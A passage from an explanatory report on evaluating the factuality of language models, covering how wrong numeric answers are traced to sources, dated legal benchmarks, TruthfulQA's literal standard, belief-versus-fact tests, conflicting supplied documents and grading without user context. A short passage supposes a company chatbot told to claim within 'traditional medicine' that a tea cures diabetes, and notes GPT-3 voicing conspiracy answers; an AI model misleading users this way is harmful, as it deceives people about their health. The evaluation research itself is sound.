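Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer for parents in Oklahoma shows how this works. Claude gave 41 percent as the standard for July 2025, which is wrong. Feng's records contain three other places where that number appears:

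| Record with the value 41% | What differs from the question | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, July 2025 | State | J |
| Oklahoma, 2018 | Year | T |
| Oklahoma, 2022, with the disregard handled the other way | Year and definition | TD |

An evaluator with only the current tables for other states would conclude that Claude had confused Oklahoma with Iowa, while one with only Oklahoma's history would call the answer outdated. GT-FENG keeps all three matches and labels the answer ambiguous. Feng calls this "shift ambiguity" because the matches point to different kinds of error.

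An answer can also have source ambiguity, meaning that its matches come from different sources. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 305 percent as the pregnancy limit in Massachusetts, where the correct figure is 205. The limit is 305 percent in both Missouri and West Virginia. Both matches have shift J, so the answer looks like a confusion between states, but there is no way to tell which of the two was the source. It could also be a one-digit error, which a table of rules could not be used to detect. The Oklahoma answer also has source ambiguity, since Iowa and Oklahoma are separate sources.

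### How the error count changes with the records

Feng then applied the method to nine models, the two above and seven with downloadable weights. They gave 981 wrong answers that stayed the same when Feng repeated the question. When Feng compared these answers only with other states' current values, 575 (58.6 percent) matched. Feng then added the asked state's earlier values, its values under the other definition, the other numbers in its data-book rows and a few federal reference values. The number of answers that matched only another state's value fell to 325 (33.1 percent). The other 250 still matched another state's value but also matched one of the added values, which for 244 of them came from the asked state's own records.

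Some of this fall would happen whatever the models had answered, because a longer list of numbers produces more chance matches. To estimate how much, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states 2,000 times, keeping them within the same topic, such as pregnancy, and repeated the count each time. If Claude's 41 percent had nothing to do with Oklahoma, it would be no more likely to match Oklahoma's records than another state's. The share fell by about 15 points on average in the shuffled data and by 25.5 points in the real data. The difference of 10.3 points (95 percent interval 7.0 to 13.8) reflects a real connection between the wrong answers and the state in the question.

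The excess varied widely between models. It was between 20 and 32 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and close to zero for four of the weaker models, which mostly repeated a few numbers for many states. In a rerun of the seven downloadable models under identical settings, the excess was 5.8 points. The connection therefore seems real, but its size depends on which models are averaged.

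Feng also proposes a single number, the FENG value, for how often wrong answers match a particular kind of rule:

FENG value = (O − N) / (W − N)

Here W is the number of wrong answers, and O is the number of wrong answers that match only one kind of rule, such as values from other states. N is the number of such matches that nearby numbers would produce. The evaluator finds N by replacing each wrong answer with slightly higher and lower numbers and checking how often those match in the same way. The FENG value is 1 if every wrong answer matches only that kind of rule, and 0 if wrong answers do so no more often than nearby numbers.

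GPT-5.6 Sol had 68 stable wrong answers. With only other states' values on file, 47 of these answers matched (O = 47), and Feng reports a result of 0.50 for (O − N) / (68 − N), which implies that N was about 26. With all the records on file, O fell to 15 and the result to −0.10, which implies that N was about 20.

All 47 of GPT's answers still equalled another state's number, so the negative value doesn't mean that GPT avoided those numbers. The value is negative because 32 of the answers now had another match as well, which removed them from O, and slightly different numbers had such extra matches less often. A FENG value therefore needs to come with a description of the records it is based on. The shuffled comparison is easier to interpret because it directly tests whether the answers are related to the state in the question.

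### Why the value alone cannot reveal the source

Feng proves that an evaluator can't always determine where the 41 percent came from, even with a complete set of records. Suppose the model drew on Iowa's current standard in one case and Oklahoma's standard from 2018 in another, and answered "41 percent" both times. An evaluator who has only the question, the answer and the table of rules sees the same evidence in both cases and must reach the same conclusion. If that conclusion names one source, it is wrong in at least one case.

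Adding records doesn't help identify where an answer came from, because a new record can add a match but never remove one. If k records match the answer and one of them is the true source, picking at random gives a 1 in k chance of being right. An evaluator can improve on this by assuming, for example, that models are more likely to recall an old value for the right state than a current value for the wrong one. That may be a good assumption, but the answer provides no evidence for it.

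Feng tested the labels by planting a source. Each prompt began with a reference entry containing a wrong value, and the seven downloadable models repeated it in 90 percent of cases. In one version, the planted value was the 2018 figure for the state in the question. When the evaluator's records contained only other states' current values, half of these answers matched nothing and the other half looked, wrongly, like confusions with another state. When the records included the state's full history, every answer matched its true source, but about half also matched another possible source. The test covers only sources in the prompt, and a number that a model recalls from training may not come from one identifiable source.

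Yes-or-no questions make it much harder to trace a wrong answer to its source. When Feng reworded the Medicaid questions to ask whether a limit exceeds some threshold, the models gave 910 stable wrong answers. Each had multiple possible sources, around 50 on average, because a wrong "yes" matches every state where the correct answer is yes.

The source of the 41 percent figure matters mainly to a developer who wants to fix the error, since the figure is wrong for the parent in Oklahoma wherever it came from. Newer training data might help with outdated values, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model from confusing two states.

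### Dated rules in French, German and Norwegian law

Tax law is a natural place to test whether models handle dates correctly, because legislatures often change rates and thresholds. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) built the FiscalQA Pro benchmark from past and present versions of the French tax code. Each of its 209 questions asks for an amount as of a particular date. To get credit, a response must give both the relevant article number and the right amount.

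Eleven models scored an average of 3.0 percent from memory and 2.7 percent when given the current text of the right article. The average was 98.3 percent with a search system that finds the article and then selects the version in force on the date in the question.

The two low scores result largely from how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models answered correctly in four attempts, and any whose answer still appeared in the current law. The 3 percent therefore does not estimate how often models get French tax law right. The 98.3 percent is more informative, because it shows that models can read an old rule correctly once they have it. But the task is easier than it sounds, since 175 of the questions include the article number and all specify a date.

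Feng also re-marked the released answers and found that better records can make outdated answers look either more or less common. When the records covered just the dates in the benchmark, only 3.1 percent of the wrong answers from memory matched a value from another date. The share that matched only other versions rose to 32.6 percent when Feng added every version of each article, then fell to 21.4 percent when Feng also added the other amounts in the correct version, such as a threshold that appears beside the rate in question.

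People seldom ask about old law as directly as the questions in FiscalQA Pro do. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the date as part of a story. In one of its 312 questions about German law, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge is available. The order was unlawful because officers in that situation still needed the judge's approval. The law changed that August, so a model that applies today's rule will get the answer wrong.

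On 113 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a fully correct outcome 35 percent of the time from memory, 64 percent with web search, and 79 to 81 percent with a search limited to the law in force on the date in the story. Web search worked noticeably worse for cases before late 2014, probably because it tends to find the current law.

Prior and colleagues also show why a correct outcome can be weak evidence. On questions about changes made after its training, ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right 40 percent of the time, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so a model can be right by luck.

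The French and German tests mark answers differently. Cymbler and colleagues use a program that looks for the right number, because they worry that a model judge might have learned the same outdated value and accept it. Prior and colleagues use a model judge but give it the reference answer, which should reduce this risk. A legal expert who marked 192 of the same answers mostly agreed with the judge. But agreement was lower for answers from memory or web search, which are the most likely to apply the wrong version of the law, than for answers from the date-limited search.

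Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on given dates, and required the answer on a final line in a fixed format so that a program could mark it. The program couldn't read 94 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, counting refusals, so the model's score of 0.5 percent is weak evidence of how much Norwegian law it knows.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the format and answered 46.7 percent of the 880 main questions correctly. Outdated values made up 6.5 percent of its answers. Most of its other errors were numbers that do not appear in the rule's recorded history. The records for some rules don't go back to the beginning, so a few of these numbers may be very old values, but outdated law doesn't seem to be the main problem here. FiscalQA Pro might suggest otherwise, but its questions were chosen because current law gives the wrong answer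 to them.

Chance matches can make old values look more important than they are, as Nicolaysen's second run shows. Models gave outdated answers 17.8 percentage points more often for rules that had changed after their training than for earlier rules. But the recently changed rules had more old values on record, so a random guess was more likely to match one. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent old value for every rule, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval that included zero. In another 219 questions, the previous value was the same as the current one, so a model with outdated knowledge would still answer correctly.

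### What these tests need and what they leave out

All these designs depend on a dated table of rules. This suits taxes and benefits, and *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), a follow-up to the Norwegian benchmark, lists a similar test for tariff rates. But even legal records can be hard to get. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of its past statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website.

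Existing tables also contain mistakes. Nicolaysen removed five questions whose answer keys were wrong for the date in the question, and Cymbler and colleagues excluded twelve of their 221 questions from scoring, eight because of errors or unclear dates. A table has to give one value for each combination of place, date and definition, so it can't easily represent a rule that lets an official decide what is "reasonable", or one that two courts interpret differently.

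The scores also leave out p(c | q), the weighting by users introduced in the first section. Feng's questions give every state equal weight, although California has more than sixty times as many residents as Wyoming. A model that answered correctly only for the ten largest states would score about 20 percent, even though its answers would be right for more than half the population.

The bigger limitation is that these tests put the context in the question. Feng asks for the July 2025 standard for parents and caretakers in a named state, without the five-point disregard. A parent in Tulsa is more likely to ask, "Do I earn too much for Medicaid?" The answer depends on the state, which the parent hasn't mentioned, and on income and household size, which aren't in the table of limits. A model that knows all 51 standards might still give this parent the wrong one if it guesses the state instead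 of asking. Feng's benchmark can't detect that mistake because every question names the state.

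## Which standard of truth applies: belief, fiction and supplied documents

A question can specify a date and place and still have two right answers. For example, the answer to "Who lived at 221B Baker Street, London, in 1895?" is Sherlock Holmes in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, but nobody in the real city, because Baker Street's house numbers didn't go that high. A grader has to know whether the question is about the stories or the real city before marking either answer.

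In this report, a question's frame is whatever its answer has to be true of. This is usually the real world, but it can also be a story, a tradition, one person's beliefs or a document the user has supplied. Benchmark builders choose a frame for every question but rarely write it into the question.

### The literal standard in TruthfulQA

In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". They count claims that hold only within a belief system or tradition as false, giving the example "Libras have friendly personalities". They compare this standard to the one that scientific articles and Wikipedia follow.

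TruthfulQA's literal standard of truth suits its aim of catching errors that models pick up from human writing. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The second answer accurately reports a superstition, but if graders accepted it as true within that tradition, they would miss the kind of error the benchmark is meant to detect. A literal standard also lets graders settle most disputes with public evidence, without deciding which traditions should be judged by their own standards of truth.

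But "You smash a mirror" is also literally true, and it gets full marks for truth. It loses points only on the separate informativeness score, where a tautology gets 0 and "I have no comment" gets 0.1 if the question has an answer.

The 2021 scores are now only of historical interest, but they show why both measures matter. With the default prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20 percent of the questions. The headline score of 58 percent came from a prompt with instructions to read each question literally, as a question about the real world, and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. Most of the gain came from abstaining, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 percent.

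The literal standard is a small inconvenience for some users. Suppose a student of astrology asks what Libras are like. "Libras are friendly" is false by this standard, and "Star signs have no effect on personality" is true but won't help in an astrology exam. "Astrologers describe Libras as friendly" is useful and literally true, because it is a claim about astrologers. The student loses nothing as long as the model attributes the description to astrologers and the grader notices the attribution.

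The same fix works for a novel. "Elizabeth Bennet marries Mr Darcy" is false of the real world, where neither existed, but adding "In *Pride and Prejudice*" at the start makes it true. Similarly, when asked what ugly ducklings become when they grow up, the human participant in the TruthfulQA study answered that in Hans Christian Andersen's tale the duckling becomes a swan. The automated judge wrongly marked this answer false.

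People who ask about a novel's plot rarely need a reminder that it is fiction, and other benchmark builders don't require one. For example, the SimpleQA grader's instructions include a question about Meredith and Derek's wedding and treat this event in a television drama as fact, although a model that took the question literally would have to reply that the characters never married anyone.

In a role-play product, starting every line with "in this story" would satisfy a literal grader but ruin the game. One TruthfulQA question is about a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life", and the reference answer is that you don't need one because vampires aren't real. That answer is fair because the question specifies real life. But a player in a horror game who asks the village priest how to keep the vampire out wants to hear about garlic on the windows, which is false by the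 literal standard.

Some TruthfulQA questions are less clear than the vampire question about which standard of truth applies. One asks for the function of a monkey's paw, and graders marked GPT-3 wrong for describing a talisman that grants wishes, as in W. W. Jacobs's short story. But such questions don't explain the low scores of 2021, because the models still did poorly when Lin and colleagues excluded the categories for fiction, proverbs, myths and subjective questions, where a false answer is unlikely to fool anyone.

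### Reporting a belief without correcting it

Sometimes the standard of truth is what one person believes. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's intake assistant that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant has to record her beliefs for the doctor. The record is correct if it matches what she believes. If the assistant writes down the medical facts instead, the doctor won't learn that she has misunderstood.

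*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish between fact, belief and knowledge. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and the first version of the study covered 15 models. In one task, the user states "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. Half of the 1,000 statements used for X are true and half are false, so any difference in accuracy between the halves shows that the model's answer depends on whether X is true, which shouldn't matter.

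The journal version of the study covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 percent for older models. The models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

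The newer models judged true statements with 91.1 percent accuracy and false ones with 91.5 percent, so they did not lack knowledge. They could also report a false belief when someone other than the user held it, as in "Mary believes that X". Their accuracy was only 1.6 percent lower when such a belief was false, compared with 15.5 percent lower for older models. However, they often failed to separate belief from fact when the user held the belief.

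Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, offer a good explanation they call task confusion, in which the model answers whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. They tested ten models with downloadable weights on 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. Task confusion would produce this reversal, because a model that checks the facts will object when someone doubts a true claim and agree when someone doubts a false one.

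A language model then sorted samples of the models' written reasoning by strategy. About 43 percent consisted mainly of fact-checking. When the claim was false, the models answered correctly in 25 percent of those samples and in 76 percent of the rest. Fact-checking may not be the cause, since some prompts may invite both fact-checking and wrong answers. Nguyen and Salim therefore changed the instructions and measured accuracy again. The table gives their results for false beliefs, averaged over the ten models.

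| Instruction | "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | "I vaguely remember" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| The model must fact-check | 37.2% | 25.0% |
| The model may fact-check | 56.8% | 39.3% |
| The model must not fact-check | 80.7% | 62.0% |

Adding one instruction removes much of the failure, so the models can do the task when told what it is. The study doesn't cover the leading closed models or multi-turn conversations.

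KaBLE probably makes the problem look worse than it would be in an ordinary chat. Asking "Do I believe that X?" right after saying that you do is strange, and a human listener might also suspect the real question is whether X is true. The multiple-choice format also rules out the best reply in most conversations, which is "Yes, you've said so, but it isn't true." These explanations wouldn't excuse the same mistake by the clinic's assistant, because its task is clear.

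The remedy also depends on the product. An instruction not to fact-check would help the intake assistant, but in a chatbot that gives health advice, it could leave the patient believing that antibiotics will cure her cold. Nguyen and Salim themselves warn that such an instruction could suppress legitimate corrections.

### When a document contradicts the world

Many deployed models answer from documents that a search system or a user has supplied. When a document contains an error, as in the Olympics on Mars example, a grader testing grounding has to accept an answer that repeats the error, while a grader testing knowledge of the world has to reject it.

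In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) give a simple case where the question is which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital, and the supplied facts wrongly name Western Australia. The right answer is Victoria.

| Answer | Mark for grounding | Mark for world knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| "Western Australia" | Right | Wrong |
| "Victoria" | Wrong | Right |
| "The document has Western Australia, but the capital of that state is Perth. Melbourne is the capital of Victoria." | Wrong, if the grader rejects claims from outside the document | Right |

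The third answer is the most useful to nearly everyone, but it would fail under a rule like the one in the FACTS grounding test. Averaging the two marks doesn't help either, because on questions like this one, a model that always follows the document and a model that always ignores it both average 50 percent.

Evaluations are more informative when they record each claim's source separately from its correctness. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, did this for questions about neighbourhoods in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. Perez gave each model a short brief of computed facts, such as the population within walking distance, then labelled every claim in its answers by source (the brief or the model's training) and by whether it was correct. Each case also included a false premise that the brief contradicted, to see whether the model would accept it.

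Across 16 model configurations, with ten runs of each case, resistance to the false premise varied more between model families and generations than between sizes. This resistance was also partly separate from how well a model read the brief. Perez points out that a score for correctness about the world doesn't show whether a model used the brief or ignored it and happened to be right.

### A setting for how far to trust the documents

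Labels like these help an evaluator but don't determine what a deployed model should tell the user. In May 2024 Google's search engine generated advice to put glue in pizza sauce. As Pham and Tran note, the answer was faithful to its retrieved source, a joke on a forum. A model that ignored retrieved documents would have avoided that mistake, but it would also miss every correct fact in them that it hadn't already learned.

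Most methods for handling such conflicts follow a fixed rule, such as trusting the document or trusting the model's memory. Pham and Tran show why no fixed rule can be best everywhere. Give a system one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. Let π be the share of documents that are right. If deployments differ only in π, the average score of a fixed rule is

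S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every document is right and S(0) its score when every document is wrong. This is a straight line, so a rule that does very well at one end and badly at the other can't be rescued by tuning in between. A system that knows π can switch to whichever behaviour is better at that point.

To measure S(1) and S(0), they built a benchmark, GRACE, which pairs each question with different sets of supplied facts: correct, incomplete, wrong, or a mix of correct and wrong. The right answer is always the one true in the real world. The first two rows of the table follow from the scores they report with correct facts and with wrong facts for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model. The last row adds their reported lead over the best fixed method. Scores are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

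| Method | 25% of documents right | 50% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the documents | −30 | 3 | 57 |
| Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge | 4 | 16 | 35 |
| Pham and Tran's system, with π set to the true share | 30 | 37 | 62 |

Of the first two rows, the ordinary prompt does much better when documents are reliable and much worse when they aren't. The new system scores highest in every column, but at 90 percent it beats the best fixed method by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

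The model first writes short notes on the question from what it learned in training. It does this in six separate runs, because learned information tends to recur across runs while guesses tend to vary. A small trained program estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then states what the documents support, what its training supports, and whether the two conflict. A second trained program gives each candidate answer a probability of being right, and the system chooses the most probable one only if that probability is above one half.

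The setting π enters at the last step. The system learned its probabilities from data in which one document in four was right, so for any answer that comes from a document it makes this adjustment:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 / 0.75]

Suppose an answer from a document has a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If nine in ten documents are right, the odds are multiplied by 27 and the probability rises to 0.98. If only one in ten is right, the odds are divided by 3 and the probability falls to 0.33, so the system no longer gives that answer.

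The size of a disagreement between a model and a document does not show which of them is right. A method called AdaCAD measures how much the document changes the model's predictions, and gives the document more weight when the change is large. But a wrong document can change the predictions of a model that knows the answer as much as a correct document changes those of a model that doesn't. When the documents were wrong, AdaCAD gave them an average weight of 0.375 in Llama-3.1-8B on questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, and 0.367 on questions that it got wrong. On the first group of questions, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary prompt.

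Results outside GRACE were weaker. On ClashEval, a benchmark in which 89 percent of the documents contain altered facts, the Qwen version of the system only tied with Astute RAG. The Llama version scored −29.1, well below the −9.5 of a method that ignores the documents and abstains on most questions. The main problem was overconfidence. The program that chooses among answers gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18 percent of the time. The method will probably need to be recalibrated for each new kind of document.

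The right setting depends on what the documents contain and what the model already knows. A high setting suits a tenants' advice service that searches current housing law. In a test on housing statutes, the models were wrong about 60 percent of the time without documents, and the Qwen system improved from 2.0 to 8.8 as π rose from 0.25 to 0.99, though the ordinary prompt still did better, at 11.4. A high setting also suits a well-kept company directory. On GRACE questions such as who owns or runs an organisation, the system lost 16 points when the supplied facts were right, probably because the model's memory was out of date.

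A low setting suits questions about well-known facts when the documents come from the open web or from a database filled in by software. Operators often won't know what share of the documents is correct, but they could estimate it by checking a sample. A rough estimate may be enough, since the overall GRACE score hardly changed between settings of 0.1 and 0.5.

If a paralegal asks for a summary of a witness statement, the summary should include what the witness claimed, even if all of it is false. No value of π suits this request, because π is an estimate of which source is right about the world. The intermediate step, in which the model reports the document's contents and its own knowledge separately, would serve the paralegal better than the final answer.

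That step can also warn people who do want the facts. When the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen gave a wrong answer without a warning 69 percent of the time with the ordinary prompt and 11 percent of the time with the two-part answer. The two-part answer also raised a false alarm for 13 percent of correct documents. Pham and Tran haven't tested whether people read the warnings or act on them.

### Norms for different kinds of conversation

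*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) asks more generally whether one notion of truth can apply across all kinds of conversation. It begins with the different things people do with sentences. "It's raining", in reply to a question about the weather in London, is an assertion, which is true if it is raining there. "Seek out therapy immediately" is a directive, which is neither true nor false. It is good advice if therapy would bring about something the listener has reason to want.

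Factuality benchmarks have no natural way to score directives. TruthfulQA's marking scheme gives subjective answers 0.5 for truth, and its example is the advice that anyone flying the US flag at night should "display it properly". Answers that score at least 0.5 count as true, so such advice raises the headline truthfulness score.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the norms of good conversation should fit its purpose, whether that is science, democratic debate or creative exchange. For example, the claim that dragons nest in the Alps would be a serious error in a biology lesson but a fine way to start a story. Their proposal is about designing chatbots rather than tests, but a benchmark builder could apply it by stating the kind of conversation in each question and grading the answer by the norms for that kind.

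Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses a simpler distinction. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know isn't a direct expression of the speaker's own view, such as a line in a role-play or an argument in a persuasive essay that the user asked for. Claude may also answer within a framework without endorsing it if the context makes the framework clear.

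This works well for the earlier examples. The priest's advice about garlic is performative. "Libras are friendly" needs no qualification when the student has just said she is revising for an astrology exam. The same sentence would mislead an employer deciding whether to hire a Libra, because the employer would take it as a fact about the applicant.

The danger of judging truth by context is that almost any falsehood is true relative to some context. A company selling herbal remedies could instruct its chatbot to answer "within traditional medicine" and then have it tell people with diabetes that a tea will cure them. In a milder case, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a conspiracy theorist's answers to other questions. Only 12.5 percent of the model's own answers were true, a result that a developer could call successful role-play.

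The best reply is that the frame has to be clear to the user, not just the developer. A finished product would normally hide a prompt like that one. A user who asked a question and got a conspiracy theory could not know it was an act, so the literal standard should apply. The diabetic customer is in the same position. Even if the page mentions traditional medicine somewhere, someone who asks whether a tea cures diabetes almost certainly wants to know whether it really does.

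This reply is convincing when the user set up the frame, as in a game or a commissioned essay. It is less convincing when the model has to infer the frame, because people differ in what is clear to them. A child may not realise that a character is inventing things, and an adult may lose track over a long conversation. The literal standard avoids these judgments, which is an advantage when many laboratories have to apply a benchmark in the same way.

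Evaluators can partly check whether a model respects the limits of a frame. After several turns of role-play, they could have the user step outside the story and ask whether garlic would really keep an intruder out. They would not score the lines in the story for factuality, but would hold the reply to the sincere question to the literal standard. The grader would need the whole conversation, since "Yes, it never fails" is acceptable when the model is speaking as the priest but false as a reply to the sincere question.

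## Who is asking: grading answers without knowing the user

A grader can know the date, place and frame of a question and still know nothing about the person asking it. For example, an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that talks about antioxidants and alertness looks fine until the grader learns that the person has high blood pressure. A grader who sees only the question and the answer has to imagine who is asking, probably someone fairly healthy and ordinary, and grades the answer by how well it would suit that person. Two graders may imagine different people, and these imagined people may not resemble the users who actually ask.

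### How much questions leave out

The coffee question comes from Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They call such questions underspecified, meaning that they omit information needed to decide which answer is right or best. To see how common these questions are, they took 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two anonymous models. GPT-4o then gave each query one or more labels.

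| Label | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 19% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 2% |

Malaviya and colleagues describe these benchmarks as full of underspecified queries, but that depends on counting open-ended queries as underspecified. For example, a schoolchild and a biochemist would want different summaries of mRNA research, but a summary can be accurate for everybody. At most a fifth of the queries were incomplete or ambiguous, and so might leave a grader unsure which answer is true.

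Benchmarks with answer keys have the problem too. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to look for underspecified questions in several well-known question-answering datasets. They found that such questions made up between 16 percent and more than half of each dataset, and that models did significantly worse on them. When the researchers added the missing details to these questions and kept the same answer keys, scores rose, though they present this gain as an upper bound.

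More specific wording can easily fill many such gaps, as it did in SimpleQA. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of two benchmarks with questions about images, gives the example "How big can this plant become?", which could mean height or diameter. But no single rewording fixes the coffee question, because the missing fact differs from one user to the next.

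### Showing the user's details to the model, the grader or both

Malaviya and colleagues wrote the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. Three language models read each query, decided whether it needed context, and wrote the questions, each with a list of possible answers. For the coffee query, one question is whether the user has hypertension. For a query about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the questions cover budget, favourite activities and travelling companions.

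All three models classified 1,881 of the queries as needing context, and these had about nine follow-up questions each. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described one consistent user. Reviewers of a sample considered about 90 percent of the answer lists realistic and 76 percent of the follow-up questions important, so about a quarter of the added context covered points that most reviewers didn't think mattered.

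The researchers next compared pairs of models in three settings: neither the models nor the graders saw the context, only the graders saw it, or both saw it. For each pair and setting, three people judged each of 100 queries, while five model judges covered the full set. The table shows how often GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash each won when compared with each other. The remaining comparisons were ties. Newer models have long since replaced both versions, which date from May and August 2024.

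| Who saw the context | Human graders: GPT-4o / Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Graders only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Models and graders | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Human graders' ranking of the models reversed only when the models, as well as the graders, saw the context. Learning about the user hardly changed graders' verdicts on answers written without that information. The reversal therefore suggests that GPT-4o was better at adapting its answers to a described user, but it is weak evidence that graders without context had misjudged the original answers.

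The human samples were also small. The percentages exclude queries with no majority verdict and correspond to 40 wins for Gemini and 33 for GPT-4o without context, a lead that could easily be due to chance. With context for both, GPT-4o won 48 to 30.

Giving context only to the graders made more difference for another pair of models. Human graders preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 405B by 59 to 38 percent without context, but by only 46 to 36 percent, with many more ties, when they knew about the user.

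The model judges judged GPT-4o's original answers differently when given context, but their instructions had also changed. The prompt with context told them to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that took more of them into account, while the prompt without context only asked which response was better. The share of ties fell from 8 percent to almost none, as you might expect if the judges had started counting the requirements each response met. Showing the judges the user's details under the original instructions would have separated the effect of the context from that of the new instructions.

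Malaviya and colleagues also report that context helped graders agree. Agreement among human graders was 66 to 71 percent without context and 74 to 76 percent when both models and graders had it, although only one of the three increases was statistically significant. Agreement among model judges rose by 3 to 11 points.

But the measure is the average share of graders who chose the majority verdict, which is high even when graders guess. If three people each toss a coin, all three agree a quarter of the time and two of the three agree the rest of the time, for an average of 75 percent. Allowing ties lowers this somewhat, but the human graders were not far above chance even with context. For five judges, chance is about 69 percent. The model judges started at 64 to 73 percent and reached 75 to 81 percent when they alone saw the context, which is a more convincing improvement.

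When given context, both people and model judges also cited style, length or formatting less often as reasons for their choice, by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and cited content more often. A grader who doesn't know what the user needs still has to choose, and may rely on features that are easy to see, such as tidy formatting.

### Which users default answers suit

If a model doesn't know who is asking, its answer may suit some people better than others. To test this, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without any context, using up to 1,000 queries for each of several user traits. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer was to different kinds of user, such as children, teenagers and older adults.

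By these ratings, the answers best suited people with a basic understanding of the topic, a Western cultural perspective and a middle or high income. They also suited young and middle-aged adults better than children or older people. Default answers unsurprisingly suit beginners better than experts, which is sensible for most questions, but the pattern for culture and income would be more worrying.

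The researchers compared Gemini's ratings with those of human graders on 25 queries for each of three traits. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the least reliable. Gemini may have relied on its own assumptions about what people with little money need. Most of the human participants came from the United States and Britain, so many of them were also guessing about people in other circumstances.

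### Safety ratings for vulnerable users

A poor fit between answer and user matters more when bad advice could hurt someone. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested advice on health and personal finance. They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts, used language models to turn them into general questions without personal details, and selected six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt and diet. One question was how to tell whether a house is too expensive.

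People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile has 14 facts, including income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients have several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little support from friends or family.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the general questions. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first with no information about the user and then for each user profile. The answers stayed the same, so any change in the ratings came from o3. The table shows the average of the three models' scores.

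| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for all three models and both topics.

The rating without a profile isn't necessarily too generous on average. Suppose, using invented shares, that 80 of every 100 people who ask about money have low vulnerability, 15 medium and 5 high. Their average rating would be about 5.3, higher than the 4.9 from the judge without a profile. The harm is concentrated among the five highly vulnerable people, whose answers rate only 3, and even an accurate average can't show this.

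However, part of the drop comes from the judge's instructions. With a profile, the judge could take off a point for a highly vulnerable user and add a point for one with strong resources. If the judge took off the full point every time, the highly vulnerable users' answers would have scored about 4 without this rule, so it could explain half of their two-point drop. It could also explain all of the increase for users with low vulnerability. The prompt also reserved its top marks for safeguards tailored to the user's circumstances, but the model had seen only a general question and couldn't know those circumstances.

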